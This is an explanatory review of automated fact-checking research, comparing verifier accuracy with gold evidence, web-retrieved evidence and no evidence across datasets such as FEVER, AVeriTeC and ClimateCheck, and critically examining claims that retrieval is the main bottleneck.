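# Web Evidence and Gold Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking

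## How an automated fact-checker works and what gold evidence is

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true. The software takes a claim, gathers relevant evidence and returns a verdict, usually with a few sentences of explanation. Researchers build these systems mostly to help professional fact-checkers, who cannot keep up with the volume of dubious statements online.

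Nearly all systems have two parts. A retriever finds evidence, and a verifier, now usually a large language model, reads the claim and the evidence and picks the verdict. Researchers can also leave out the retriever and give the verifier evidence that human annotators selected or wrote for that claim. *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking* (Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) calls this gold evidence, defined as the clean set of relevant evidence needed to reach the label, and contrasts it with noisy evidence, which also includes irrelevant material. Verifiers usually score higher on gold evidence than on retrieved evidence. Explaining the difference requires both scores to measure the same thing, which is hard to ensure.

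### One claim, from query to verdict

The claim "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years" is dated 2 November 2020 and attributed to the US congressman Morgan Griffith. It comes from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that journalists had already checked, and *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) prints it with its evidence. It is easy to trace the claim through the baseline system published with the collection in *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), because each step is a separate component.

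The system first reduces the claim to its verbs, nouns and adjectives and searches for those words. Griffith's claim becomes roughly "USA succeeded reducing greenhouse emissions previous years". The system also gives a language model the ten most similar claims in the training data, each with the questions a human annotator asked about it. The model writes similar questions about the new claim, and the system uses them as further searches. A good question about Griffith's claim would ask for total US emissions in a particular year, since the claim contains no year or number.

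The system sends each query to Google with a date filter that returns only pages published before the claim, and keeps the distinct pages among the first 30 results. It then downloads these pages and extracts their text. In a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC, one team found that the organisers' scraper had failed at this step on at least one annotator-chosen page for 297 of 500 claims.

The downloaded pages contain far more text than the verifier receives. The system first keeps the 100 sentences that score highest on BM25, a word-matching formula that favours sentences sharing rare words with the claim. For each sentence, a language model writes a question that the sentence answers. A second model ranks these question-and-answer pairs by relevance and keeps the top three.

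The verifier labels each of the three pairs as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant, and a fixed rule turns those labels into a verdict. The verdict is "supported" if all the relevant pairs support the claim, "refuted" if they all refute it, "conflicting evidence" if there are some of each, and "not enough information" if no pairs are relevant. For Griffith's claim, the human annotators had found that gross US emissions were 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017, a fall of about 12%, and that carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. Their verdict was "conflicting evidence", a label that also covers cherry-picking. Even if its verifier read the evidence correctly, a system whose search found only the 2007 and 2017 figures would return "supported", and one that found only the article about 2018 would return "refuted".

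Last, another model writes the justification, a sentence or so on how the evidence leads to the verdict.

Newer systems give most of these steps to one language model. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) uses a small model with 4 billion parameters, which plans the queries, sends them to Google, and either summarises each page in at most five sentences or discards it. The model then writes a synthesis and decides whether to search again before giving a verdict and an explanation. Checking a claim takes about 66 seconds on a data-centre chip. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into more stages. It separates retrieval, search control (what to ask, and whether to ask again), selection of the few passages that the verifier will read, judgement, and validation. Validation applies a set of rules that can overturn a verdict if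 the model cannot point to a passage that supports it. An error can occur at any of these stages, and it is impossible to tell which from a single accuracy figure.

### How annotators made the gold evidence

Much of the research uses two collections of claims. The older one is FEVER, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Annotators received sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages and wrote short factual claims from them. They then altered the claims in six ways, such as negating a claim or replacing an entity with a similar one. Other annotators, who did not know the source sentence, labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also recorded the Wikipedia sentences that justified the decision, which are the gold evidence. These sentences alone had to give a reader strong reason to believe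 the claim true or false. By that standard, "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because she could be a citizen of both countries.

FEVER has 185,445 claims, about 17% of which need several sentences in combination as evidence. The evidence is good but incomplete. When expert annotators searched for every usable sentence without a time limit, they found that the regular annotators had identified 72% of them. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no gold evidence, so testing a verifier on gold evidence requires filler for these claims. One of Thorne and colleagues' verifiers reached 88.0% accuracy on gold evidence when the filler was a random Wikipedia sentence, but 80.8% when it was a sentence from the page closest to the claim.

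AVeriTeC, from 2023, uses real claims instead of manufactured ones. Schlichtkrull and colleagues started from 8,000 articles by fact-checking organisations, and a different annotator handled each phase of the work. The first extracted the claim and added the context it needed to stand alone. The second broke the journalist's reasoning into questions, answered them using pages the article linked to or a search bar restricted to earlier dates, and gave a verdict. The fact-checking article itself could not serve as evidence. The third, who never saw the article, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts disagreed, new annotators repeated the last two phases, and if the verdicts still disagreed, the claim was discarded.

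AVeriTeC contains 4,568 claims from 50 organisations, with an average of 2.6 questions per claim. It uses FEVER's three labels and adds a fourth for conflicting evidence. The claims are split by date, with the earliest 3,068 for training, the next 500 for development and the latest 1,000 for testing. The organisers of the 2024 competition added 1,215 newer claims, for a total of 5,783, and Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, added a test set of 1,000 more from 2024. Annotators agreed less on the labels of AVeriTeC's real claims than on those of FEVER's manufactured ones. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.50 for AVeriTeC and 0.68 for FEVER.

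A cheaper method needs no new annotators. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses the fact-checkers' own article as gold evidence, after a language model has deleted every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict. The remaining text was still written by someone who knew the verdict. "Gold evidence" can therefore mean a Wikipedia sentence, an annotator's answer to an annotator's question, or most of a professional fact-check. A verifier's score on one of these is a poor guide to its score on another.

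### Four conditions for testing a verifier

In the claim-only condition, the verifier sees the claim but no evidence. A good score means that the model learned the relevant facts in training or that the wording of the claims gives the label away, and we can't tell which from the score alone. To test for the wording problem, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in the claims, with no evidence or knowledge of the world. It beat random guessing by 26.7 points of macro-F1 (explained below) on social-media claims about the climate, and by 6.5 points on expert-written biomedical claims. A verifier that does well on the climate claims may therefore be relying on their wording rather than on knowledge of the subject.

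The gold condition tests the verifier alone, so search is not to blame if the verifier fails there. It does not test whether any search would have found the gold evidence, or how the verifier copes with long, messy pages, since an annotator's answer is a clean sentence or two. Pavlíček and colleagues use a similar condition as a control. For 100 AVeriTeC claims, they gave their system small stores that held only the annotators' 282 question-and-answer units, so that almost any search would find them. They then ran the same claims against the full archive of 72,768 web documents. They do not treat either condition as equivalent to open web search.

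That archive is a knowledge store, a fixed collection of saved pages for each claim that replaces live search. The organisers of the 2024 competition built theirs because search-engine fees had made the original baseline too expensive to run. They had a language model write queries from the claim, the gold questions and the gold answers, plus distractor queries with altered names, dates and events. They saved the first page of Google results for each query, added the annotators' own pages and shuffled them all, giving an average of 955 documents per claim. Everyone searches the same pages, and anyone can repeat the test. But no real system has the gold questions and answers to search with. Akhtar and colleagues measured this advantage on 20 development claims. Searching Google for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 of them, and adding machine-written questions raised that to 9.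 With the annotators' questions it was 16, and with the full set of queries behind the store it was 19. A knowledge store tests whether a system can pick the right pages from a collection that contains them. It also penalises systems that take a different route to the answer, since the pages they need may not have been saved.

Live web search is the condition closest to actual use, but its results change from week to week, and date filters are only as accurate as the search engine's estimate of when a page appeared. Some tools have no date filter. Putta and colleagues could not restrict GPT-4o's built-in search by date, and it often retrieved the fact-checks that the labels came from, a form of leakage.

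Published comparisons often mix these conditions. In the results Putta and colleagues collected on AVeriTeC, a system with a 70-billion-parameter model and the knowledge store scored 75.2%, while ClaimCheck, with a small model and live search, scored 76.4%. Because the two systems also differ in model and pipeline, the 1.2-point gap doesn't show whether live search works better than a store.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the evidence-conditioned score

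Accuracy is the share of claims that get the right verdict. It is misleading when one label dominates, as "refuted" does in fact-checking because journalists mostly pick dubious claims to check. If 100 claims include 70 labeled "refuted", 20 "supported", 5 "not enough information" and 5 "conflicting", a program that ignores its input and always answers "refuted" gets 70% accuracy.

Macro-F1 is designed to reveal this problem. For each label, F1 is twice the number of claims the system correctly gave that label, divided by the sum of the number of claims it gave that label and the number that truly have it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so the 5 conflicting claims count as much as the 70 refuted ones. The table compares the constant program with an invented system that tries to tell the labels apart.

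| Label | Claims | Always "refuted": correct | F1 | Invented system: times given | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 70 | 70 | 0.82 | 55 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Supported | 20 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 14 | 0.64 |
| Not enough information | 5 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Conflicting evidence | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.31 |
| All | 100 | accuracy 70% | macro 0.21 | 100 | accuracy 69% | macro 0.52 |

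On accuracy the constant program wins by a point. On macro-F1 it has less than half the score of the other system.

Real collections are about this lopsided. In the AVeriTeC sample that Pavlíček and colleagues used, always answering "refuted" would score 66%, one point more than their own system scored in its easiest condition. So they also report balanced accuracy, the average over labels of the share of claims the system gets right. Their system scored 57.6% on this measure, compared with 25% for always answering "refuted". In the 2025 test set, 71.9% of claims are refuted. Putta and colleagues report that GPT-4o without evidence scored 53.2% on development claims, 61.0% of which are refuted, so it did worse than always answering "refuted" would.

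Neither measure takes the evidence into account. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which ChatGPT correctly judged a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens to be supported, but backed its verdict with a nonexistent statement from the US Department of Agriculture. An evidence-conditioned score is meant to withhold credit in such cases by counting a verdict only if the evidence submitted with it is good enough. FEVER's version requires a complete set of the annotators' sentences for every supported or refuted claim. Thorne and colleagues' best system had 50.9% accuracy without this requirement and 31.9% with it.

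Exact matching against gold evidence cannot work on the open web, because many pages contain the same fact. The original AVeriTeC score instead pairs the system's questions and answers with the gold ones to maximize total word overlap, divides that total by the number of gold pairs, and gives zero to any claim that scores below 0.25. This threshold is strict, because even two sets of human annotators working on the same 100 claims matched each other's questions and answers with an average score of only 0.22, often because they had used different sources to reach the same verdict.

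Since 2025 the competition has used a method from *Ev2R* (2024). A language model splits the gold evidence into single facts and checks whether the system's evidence supports each one. The method can also check the system's evidence against the gold evidence, but the organisers omit this step so as not to penalise extra background. The verdict counts only if the system's evidence covers more than half of the gold facts. Suppose the model splits the evidence on Griffith's claim into three facts: the total for 2007, the total for 2017 and the rise in 2018. A system that finds only one of them fails even if its verdict is right, while a system that finds two passes the evidence test but still gets no credit if it wrongly answers "supported". Scores from before 2025 are not comparable with later ones.

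### The evidence gap and the benefit of retrieval

The evidence gap is a verifier's accuracy with gold evidence minus its accuracy with retrieved evidence on the same claims. The benefit of retrieval is its accuracy with retrieved evidence minus its accuracy with the claim alone. For example, if a verifier gets 60 of 100 claims right from the claim alone, 70 with retrieved evidence and 85 with gold evidence, its evidence gap is 15 points and its benefit of retrieval is 10 points. Gold evidence improves accuracy by 25 points over the claim alone, and retrieved evidence provides 10 of those points. The verifier gets another 15 claims wrong even with gold evidence, and these are not part of the evidence gap.

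The gap and the benefit can change independently. If the claim-only score were 75 instead of 60, the gap would still be 15, but the benefit would be −5, and the system would score higher without searching. Retrieval does sometimes lower accuracy. Usmanova and colleagues gave the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model the same prompt with and without retrieved evidence, and retrieval raised its accuracy by 21.6 points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 24.4 points on the climate claims from social media. Both the gap and the benefit are also net figures, so a benefit of 10 could mean that, out of 100 claims, retrieval corrected ten verdicts, or that it corrected eighteen and made eight others wrong.

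The gap between gold-evidence and full-pipeline results is meaningful only if both use the same score. On FEVER's development claims, the better verifier of Thorne and colleagues had 80.8% accuracy with gold sentences and 52.1% in the full pipeline, a gap of 28.7 points. Its evidence-conditioned score in the full pipeline was 32.6%. Subtracting that from the gold figure gives a gap of 48 points, but the extra 19 or so points come from claims where the verdict was right and the sentences were not the ones the annotators chose.

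The AVeriTeC baseline had a macro-F1 of 0.17 without evidence and 0.49 with gold evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report 0.23 with retrieved evidence, but the four per-label F1 scores beside it average 0.34, so the gap between gold and retrieved evidence is either 26 points or 15. In the per-label scores, most of the loss is on claims labelled "not enough information", where F1 fell from 0.59 with gold evidence to 0.16 with retrieved evidence. On refuted claims it fell only from 0.74 to 0.69.

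Small differences in score between methods may be noise. Usmanova and colleagues treat differences under about 5 points as label noise. They had two language models re-examine 40 apparent errors, and both models attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels. Pavlíček and colleagues resent 293 requests unchanged to their verifier and got a different verdict on 20 of them. The changes nearly cancelled out in the totals, but the researchers still don't count a difference of up to four points as an advantage for either method.

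## The case that retrieval is what limits accuracy

The most common explanation for the evidence gap is that current models reason well enough over good evidence, and most wrong verdicts occur because the retriever never found the pages that settle the claim. In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues called retrieval the "primary bottleneck" and expected better retrieval to raise accuracy more than a better verifier would. Their argument rests on an experiment that keeps the model, prompt and claims the same, replaces the retrieved evidence with gold evidence, and counts how many more verdicts are correct. Because only the evidence changes, they argue, the model's reasoning can't be responsible for the difference.

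### Earlier comparisons

Researchers have run versions of this experiment since the first large collections appeared. The 28.7-point gap on FEVER dates from 2018. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a gap on AVeriTeC in 2023 and blamed the search, which had found useful pages for fewer than half of the claims they checked by hand. Good evidence sometimes scored low on their evidence measure because it was worded differently, but low scores came much more often from evidence that was wrong.

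In *SciFact-Open* (2022), Wadden and colleagues took systems built to check biomedical claims against a small collection of research abstracts and had them search 500,000 abstracts instead. F1 fell by at least 15 points.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, tried to reproduce the conditions a fact-checker faces when a claim is new. They used 200 claims that the US site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Their system broke each claim into yes/no questions, searched the web for them, summarised the four best documents and passed the summaries to a trained classifier. The classifier got 51 of the 200 ratings right (25.5%) from the claim and its speaker alone. It got 66 right (33.0%) with web pages that were older than the claim and did not come from fact-checking sites, and 115 (57.5%) with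 PolitiFact's own justification, minus the sentence that states the rating. The evidence gap between these last two results was 24.5 points, about three times the 7.5 points gained from retrieval.

They then lifted both restrictions on the search, though they still excluded PolitiFact. Accuracy rose to 49.0%, and most of the gap seemed to disappear. Chen and colleagues attribute this to leakage, because the search was now finding fact-checks published after the claim. Their results also suggest that such gaps are unstable. On another 200 claims, used for development, the same restricted system scored 40.5% and the version with the justification 52.5%, a gap of 12 points instead of 24.5.

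### Four collections and four retrievers

Usmanova and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models on AVeriTeC and three other collections. SciFact has 1,409 expert-written claims about biomedical findings and 5,183 research abstracts to search. ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia passages. ClimateCheck pairs social-media posts about the climate with 394,269 scientific abstracts, so a system has to match slang and hashtags to journal prose.

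Two of the four retrievers in the test, BM25 and the simpler TF-IDF, match words. Like BM25, TF-IDF favours rare shared words, but it does not correct for document length. The other two match text by meaning and come from AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, the systems that placed first and second in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. The table gives each retriever's recall in the top five results, which is the share of the gold evidence it placed there.

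| Collection | Documents to search | TF-IDF | BM25 | SANCTUARY | AIC CTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 32,818 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 0.217 | 0.213 | 0.650 | 0.731 |
| ClimateCheck | 394,269 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.116 | 0.102 |
| ClimateFEVER | 5,240 | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.193 | 0.243 |

Outside SciFact, no retriever found as much as a quarter of the gold evidence. This looks like the strongest part of the case, but the AVeriTeC row needs some care. Recall there depends on the collection's word-overlap score, so a different page with the same fact may not count. TF-IDF's recall is also the same in the top 20 results as in the top five. Usmanova and colleagues explain that most claims have only one gold document, so nothing is left to find once the search has it. But that only covers claims whose document was already in the top five. A longer list should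 sometimes find the document for the other claims, and SANCTUARY's recall does rise, from 0.077 to 0.169.

Low recall also didn't prevent good verdicts. SANCTUARY had the best accuracy of any system on AVeriTeC, 70.9%, with a top-five recall of 0.077. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters reached 70.8% with BM25 evidence. These models probably knew many of the answers already and also read useful pages that the annotators hadn't chosen.

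### What gold evidence adds

For the main experiment, Usmanova and colleagues used the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and trained neither for fact-checking. The table gives accuracy in percent without evidence and with BM25 evidence, and the points gained when gold evidence replaced retrieved evidence.

| Collection | 8B, claim only | 8B, BM25 | 8B, gain from gold | 70B, claim only | 70B, BM25 | 70B, gain from gold |
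|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 31.0 | 52.6 | +16 | 64.0 | 70.8 | +14 |
| SciFact | 46.0 | 46.3 | +19 | 47.0 | 47.3 | +18 |
| ClimateCheck | 52.6 | 28.2 | +14 | 53.9 | 34.5 | +15 |
| ClimateFEVER | 39.0 | 42.9 | +20 | 24.0 | 44.2 | +22 |

Gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points in all eight cases, well above the roughly 5 points that Usmanova and colleagues attribute to label noise. They measured these gains against TF-IDF evidence, not the BM25 evidence in the neighbouring columns, so adding the columns gives only a rough estimate of accuracy with gold evidence.

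The same results give weaker support to the claim that better retrieval improves accuracy more than a better verifier does. The claim easily holds on SciFact and ClimateFEVER, where moving from the small Llama to the large one with the same BM25 evidence adds only about a point. On AVeriTeC, though, that move adds 18.2 points, more than either model gained from gold evidence. The verifier also seems to matter a lot in one SciFact comparison, where AIC CTU found more of the gold evidence than SANCTUARY did but had lower accuracy, 56.6% against 70.2%.

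A gain of 14 to 22 points also leaves many errors. By the rough addition above, Llama 70B would still get about a third of SciFact claims wrong with the gold evidence in its prompt. Pavlíček and colleagues found that their system had the complete reference evidence for 56 of the 62 errors it made on claims with evidence.

### Retrieved evidence that lowers accuracy

On ClimateCheck, BM25 evidence lowered the small Llama's score by 24.4 points and the large one's by 19.4. A logistic regression given only the words of the claim scored 60.2% there, higher than every system that used evidence. There are a few ways that using evidence can be worse than using none.

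The simplest explanation is that the passages are irrelevant and the prompt tells the model to judge by them. Usmanova and colleagues ask the model what the evidence says, whether it directly addresses the claim and how the two are related. They define "not enough information" as evidence that is insufficient to decide. A model that follows these instructions will abstain when it gets useless passages, even if it would have answered correctly from memory. In one of their examples, a post similar to "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast #climatecrisis" shares no words with the abstracts that support it. The search therefore returned an unrelated document about sea-surface temperature, and the model answered "not enough information". The average vocabulary overlap between claims and their gold evidence is 0.047 in ClimateCheck, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.093 in AVeriTeC. Usmanova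 and colleagues identify abstention as the dominant error of language models on the informal and scientific collections.

False evidence can also lead a model to abandon a correct verdict. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first asked seven models for verdicts without evidence, several times per claim. For the claims a model got right every time, they then showed it evidence that GPT-4o had falsified by swapping key names or reversing the meaning. Llama 3 8B kept its correct verdict on about 30% of these claims, and DeepSeek-V3 on about 72%.

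Accuracy also depends heavily on how bad the evidence is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0% on English claims with gold evidence. Deleting some of the sentences closest to the claim lowered accuracy to 55.8%, and altering details in them instead lowered it to 22.1%. On German claims, replacing some sentences with random ones lowered accuracy only from 70.5% to 66.8%, while altering the key sentences lowered it to 30.5%. But most of the gold text remained alongside the random sentences, so this is an easier test than a search that found nothing useful. The scores also cover only false claims, and a model that follows falsified evidence is doing what the prompt asked.

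The ClimateCheck result is less reliable than it looks. Annotators labelled each pairing of a claim with an abstract and gave no claim an overall verdict (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, *ClimateCheck 2026*). The same claim can be labelled "supports" with one abstract and "not enough information" with another. Even after a recent expansion, the collection has only 958 distinct claims, in 4,927 pairs. Usmanova and colleagues count 3,199 claims in it, so their items are presumably pairs. If so, a system that retrieves a different abstract, finds that it doesn't address the claim and abstains is marked wrong, even though its label is right for the abstract it read. If they also split the pairs at random, the same claim could be in both the training and the test data, which would inflate the scores of classifiers that see only the claim.

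The published scores for Llama 70B with BM25 evidence on ClimateCheck are also inconsistent. The main results give an accuracy of 34.5% and a macro-F1 of 0.32, but the breakdown by label gives F1 scores of 0.62, 0.47 and 0.42, which average 0.50. When a model gives every claim one of the labels, accuracy is an average of the F1 scores, with each label weighted by the number of claims that received it plus the number that truly have it. Accuracy therefore can't be lower than the lowest F1 score, which is 0.42 here. If the breakdown is correct, BM25 evidence raised this model's macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.50. For Llama 8B, the breakdown still shows a drop, from 0.47 to 0.33, so the harm to the smaller model seems real and the harm to the larger one is in doubt.

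### Claude Opus 4.8 under three conditions

Llama 3.1 is an old model and a better one might do better, so Usmanova and colleagues ran the three conditions on a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with the same prompt each time. They used 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck. The retrieved evidence was three passages from a single TF-IDF search. The samples are small enough that the results can be converted back into counts and examined claim by claim.

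| Evidence | AVeriTeC, correct of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| Three TF-IDF passages | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Gold evidence | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

On AVeriTeC, the model's accuracy is 49 points higher with gold evidence than with retrieved passages, a gap of 31 claims. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck even for a frontier model. But most of the gap comes from retrieved passages lowering accuracy. The model got 51 claims right with no evidence, 24 with retrieved passages and 55 with gold evidence. On ClimateCheck, the gap is 6 claims. Compared with no evidence, the model got 5 fewer right with retrieved passages and 1 more with gold evidence.

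A score of 24 out of 63 (38%) is strangely low for a model this good. Llama 8B scored 52.6% on AVeriTeC with evidence from BM25, which has about the same recall, and always answering "refuted" would get about 60% if the sample resembles the rest of the collection. The most likely reason is that the model abstained whenever its three passages were useless. Only about 7% of AVeriTeC claims have the label "not enough information", so abstaining is nearly always wrong. On ClimateCheck about 42% of the pairs have that label, so abstaining is wrong much less often, and the loss there was indeed much smaller. This is an inference, since the published results for this test give only accuracy and macro-F1. It would also explain why the stronger model did worse than the weaker ones, as a model that follows the prompt more strictly would abstain more often.

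The retriever in this test is very weak. It made one search with the words of the claim and kept three passages. A version that could search a second time got 30 of the 63 right instead of 24. Systems with better retrieval do far better on AVeriTeC with weaker models. In the results that Putta and colleagues collected, GPT-4o scored 53.2% without evidence, and InFact, which uses GPT-4o to search the AVeriTeC knowledge store, scored 72.4%. The knowledge store contains the annotators' own pages, so this comparison overstates the benefit of retrieval, but retrieval did at least raise accuracy instead of lowering it. On ClimateCheck, Abu Ahmad and colleagues report that the best retrievers built for its competition have a top-five recall of 0.40 to 0.45 on the competition's test set. That is about five times what Usmanova and colleagues measured for TF-IDF on their own split. So most of the 49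 points measure the effect of one crude search on a model that mostly knew the answers, and they are little help in estimating the gap that a serious system would have.

The samples are small enough that some of these differences could be chance. The drop from 51 to 24 correct verdicts is far too large for that, however the correct answers overlap between the two conditions, but the rise from 51 to 55 with gold evidence is not. At best, gold evidence corrected four verdicts and spoiled none, and a sign test gives four changes in the same direction a 1 in 8 probability under chance. If it corrected seven and spoiled three, the evidence is weaker still. On ClimateCheck, the drop from 38 to 33 has a probability of 1 in 16 in the best case, and the difference between 38 and 39 is not meaningful. Usmanova and colleagues have shown that bad evidence hurts Claude Opus 4.8 on AVeriTeC, but not that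 good evidence helps it.

Using the same model in both conditions doesn't rule out reasoning as a cause of the gap, because the gap depends on how the verifier reacts to bad evidence as well as on how bad the evidence is. A verifier that detected that its three passages were useless and answered from memory instead would score about 81% in the retrieved condition, which would shrink the gap to about 6 points without any change to the search. That behaviour may not be desirable, though. A verdict from memory has no source that a reader can check, and some of the 51 may be verdicts that the model memorised from published fact-checks. Someone who thinks a fact-checker should judge only by its evidence will see the 24 as the right response to a failed search, and will agree with Usmanova and colleagues that the search needs fixing.

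The effect of retrieved evidence seems to depend heavily on what the model already knows. On AVeriTeC, it raised Llama 8B's score by 21.6 points from 31.0% and Llama 70B's by 6.8 points from 64.0%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.8's by 42.9 points from 81.0%. The retrievers and samples differ, so this is only suggestive, but bad search results can do less damage to a model that gets few answers right without them.

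### Health claims and numerical claims

Results on health claims support the retrieval view better than the Claude test does. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) tested the same three conditions on 1,752 claims from five health collections, using abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, as the retrieved evidence. Language models that returned only a verdict had a macro-F1 of 0.331 without evidence, 0.343 with retrieved abstracts and 0.648 with gold evidence. The models scored poorly without evidence and retrieved abstracts barely helped, but gold evidence almost doubled the score, as one would expect if retrieval were what limited accuracy.

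Smaller classifiers that Deka and Singh trained on the same collections showed the same pattern as Claude instead. Their macro-F1 was 0.547 from the claim alone, 0.386 with retrieved abstracts and 0.692 with gold evidence. For every 100 claims, retrieval made about 28 correct verdicts wrong and corrected about 15 wrong ones. The gold figure may be a little high because the gold evidence for 588 of the test claims also appears word for word in the training data.

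Deka and Singh also propose a measure of how much of the benefit of gold evidence a search recovers. For each claim, C, R and G are the probabilities that the verifier gives to the correct label from the claim alone, with retrieved evidence and with gold evidence. The recovered share is (R − C) / (G − C), limited to between −1 and 1 and averaged over the claims where gold evidence helps. If gold evidence raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.9 and the retrieved abstract lowers it to 0.3, the share is −0.2. The averages for the three classifiers they tested were −0.11, −0.15 and −0.20, so on claims where gold evidence helps, the abstracts PubMed returned moved the verifier away from the correct label on average.

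The results behind those averages differed widely between collections. On PubMedQA, which is built from questions about PubMed abstracts, the search put the right article in the top ten for about 90% of claims, and retrieval raised the language models' macro-F1 from 0.12 to 0.50. On PUBHEALTH, which has claims from public-health news, the search found the right article for about 5%, and macro-F1 fell from 0.26 to 0.22. On SciFact, the search never put the annotators' article in the top ten, but macro-F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.49. As on AVeriTeC, a search can be useful without finding the annotators' documents.

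Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, make a similar argument with a stronger verifier, GPT-5.4, and a store of 30.3 million medical passages. The store contains 81% to 90% of the gold passages for SciFact and SciFact-Open, and F1 on those collections is about 0.7. F1 is 0.4 to 0.5 on two collections whose gold evidence comes largely from news and other web pages outside the store. It is below 0.1 on statements taken from chatbots' long medical answers, which may have no matching evidence anywhere. Huang and colleagues call retrieval quality the "binding constraint" when the right passage sits among millions of others. However, this isn't a controlled comparison, because the claims differ as well as the evidence. When they varied one component at a time, on a subset of the chatbot statements that clinicians had double-checked, the choice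 of verifier mattered more than the choice of retriever. F1 ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 across six verifiers and from 0.29 to 0.35 across four retrievers.

For claims about numbers, the gap between retrieved and gold evidence is much smaller. In *QuanTemp* (2024), the best system had a weighted F1 (an average that counts common labels more) of 64.9 with retrieved evidence and 69.8 with gold evidence. A follow-up, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), reports accuracy for the same kind of classifier trained separately under three conditions: 63.2% without evidence, 65.3% with evidence collected from the web and 69.7% with the fact-checkers' own write-ups. The last two differ by 4.4 points.

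The follow-up also directly tests whether better search produces better verdicts. Searching with the claim itself found 32% of the relevant evidence in the top ten results, while searching with queries reconstructed from the fact-checkers' write-ups, which no real system would have, found 54%. With the better search, macro-F1 rose from 55.3 to 58.9 and accuracy stayed at 66.5%. The researchers attribute the limited improvement mostly to the verifiers, which handle ranges, thresholds and other numerical context badly.

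## The case for a curated database instead of open web search

If fact-checking systems fail because of poor search results, one remedy is to replace open web search with a maintained database of articles by professional fact-checkers, who have already investigated tens of thousands of claims. The argument is that general search engines don't reliably put good sources at the top of their results, while every article in the database comes from a professional. The main evidence is *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims and found that a database of fact-checks raised scores much more than web search or step-by-step reasoning did.

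### The PolitiFact experiment

DeVerna and colleagues downloaded PolitiFact's archive, from its launch in 2007 to October 2024, and had GPT-3.5 summarise each article in a paragraph. After they removed articles that had not downloaded properly, 24,451 summaries remained. Two people compared 100 of the summaries with the original articles and found only three minor inaccuracies. The researchers added PolitiFact's verdict to the end of each summary.

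Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it. It then chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings ("true", "mostly true", "half true", "mostly false", "false" and "pants on fire") or answered "not enough information". Nine of the models were standard chatbots, four were reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, and two were versions of GPT-4o with built-in web search. Two of the Google models could also run with web search turned on. In the database condition, each model also received the three, six or nine summaries closest in meaning to the claim.

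The table gives macro-F1 on the 6,137 claims that every model completed, with six summaries in the database condition. A dash means the researchers did not test a search version.

| Model | Claim only | Web search | Database | Search and database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
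| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

The standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32 when given only the claim. Reasoning helped little. Three of the four reasoning models beat their standard counterparts, by 0.06 on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than its counterpart. Built-in search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but lowered the scores of both Gemini models.

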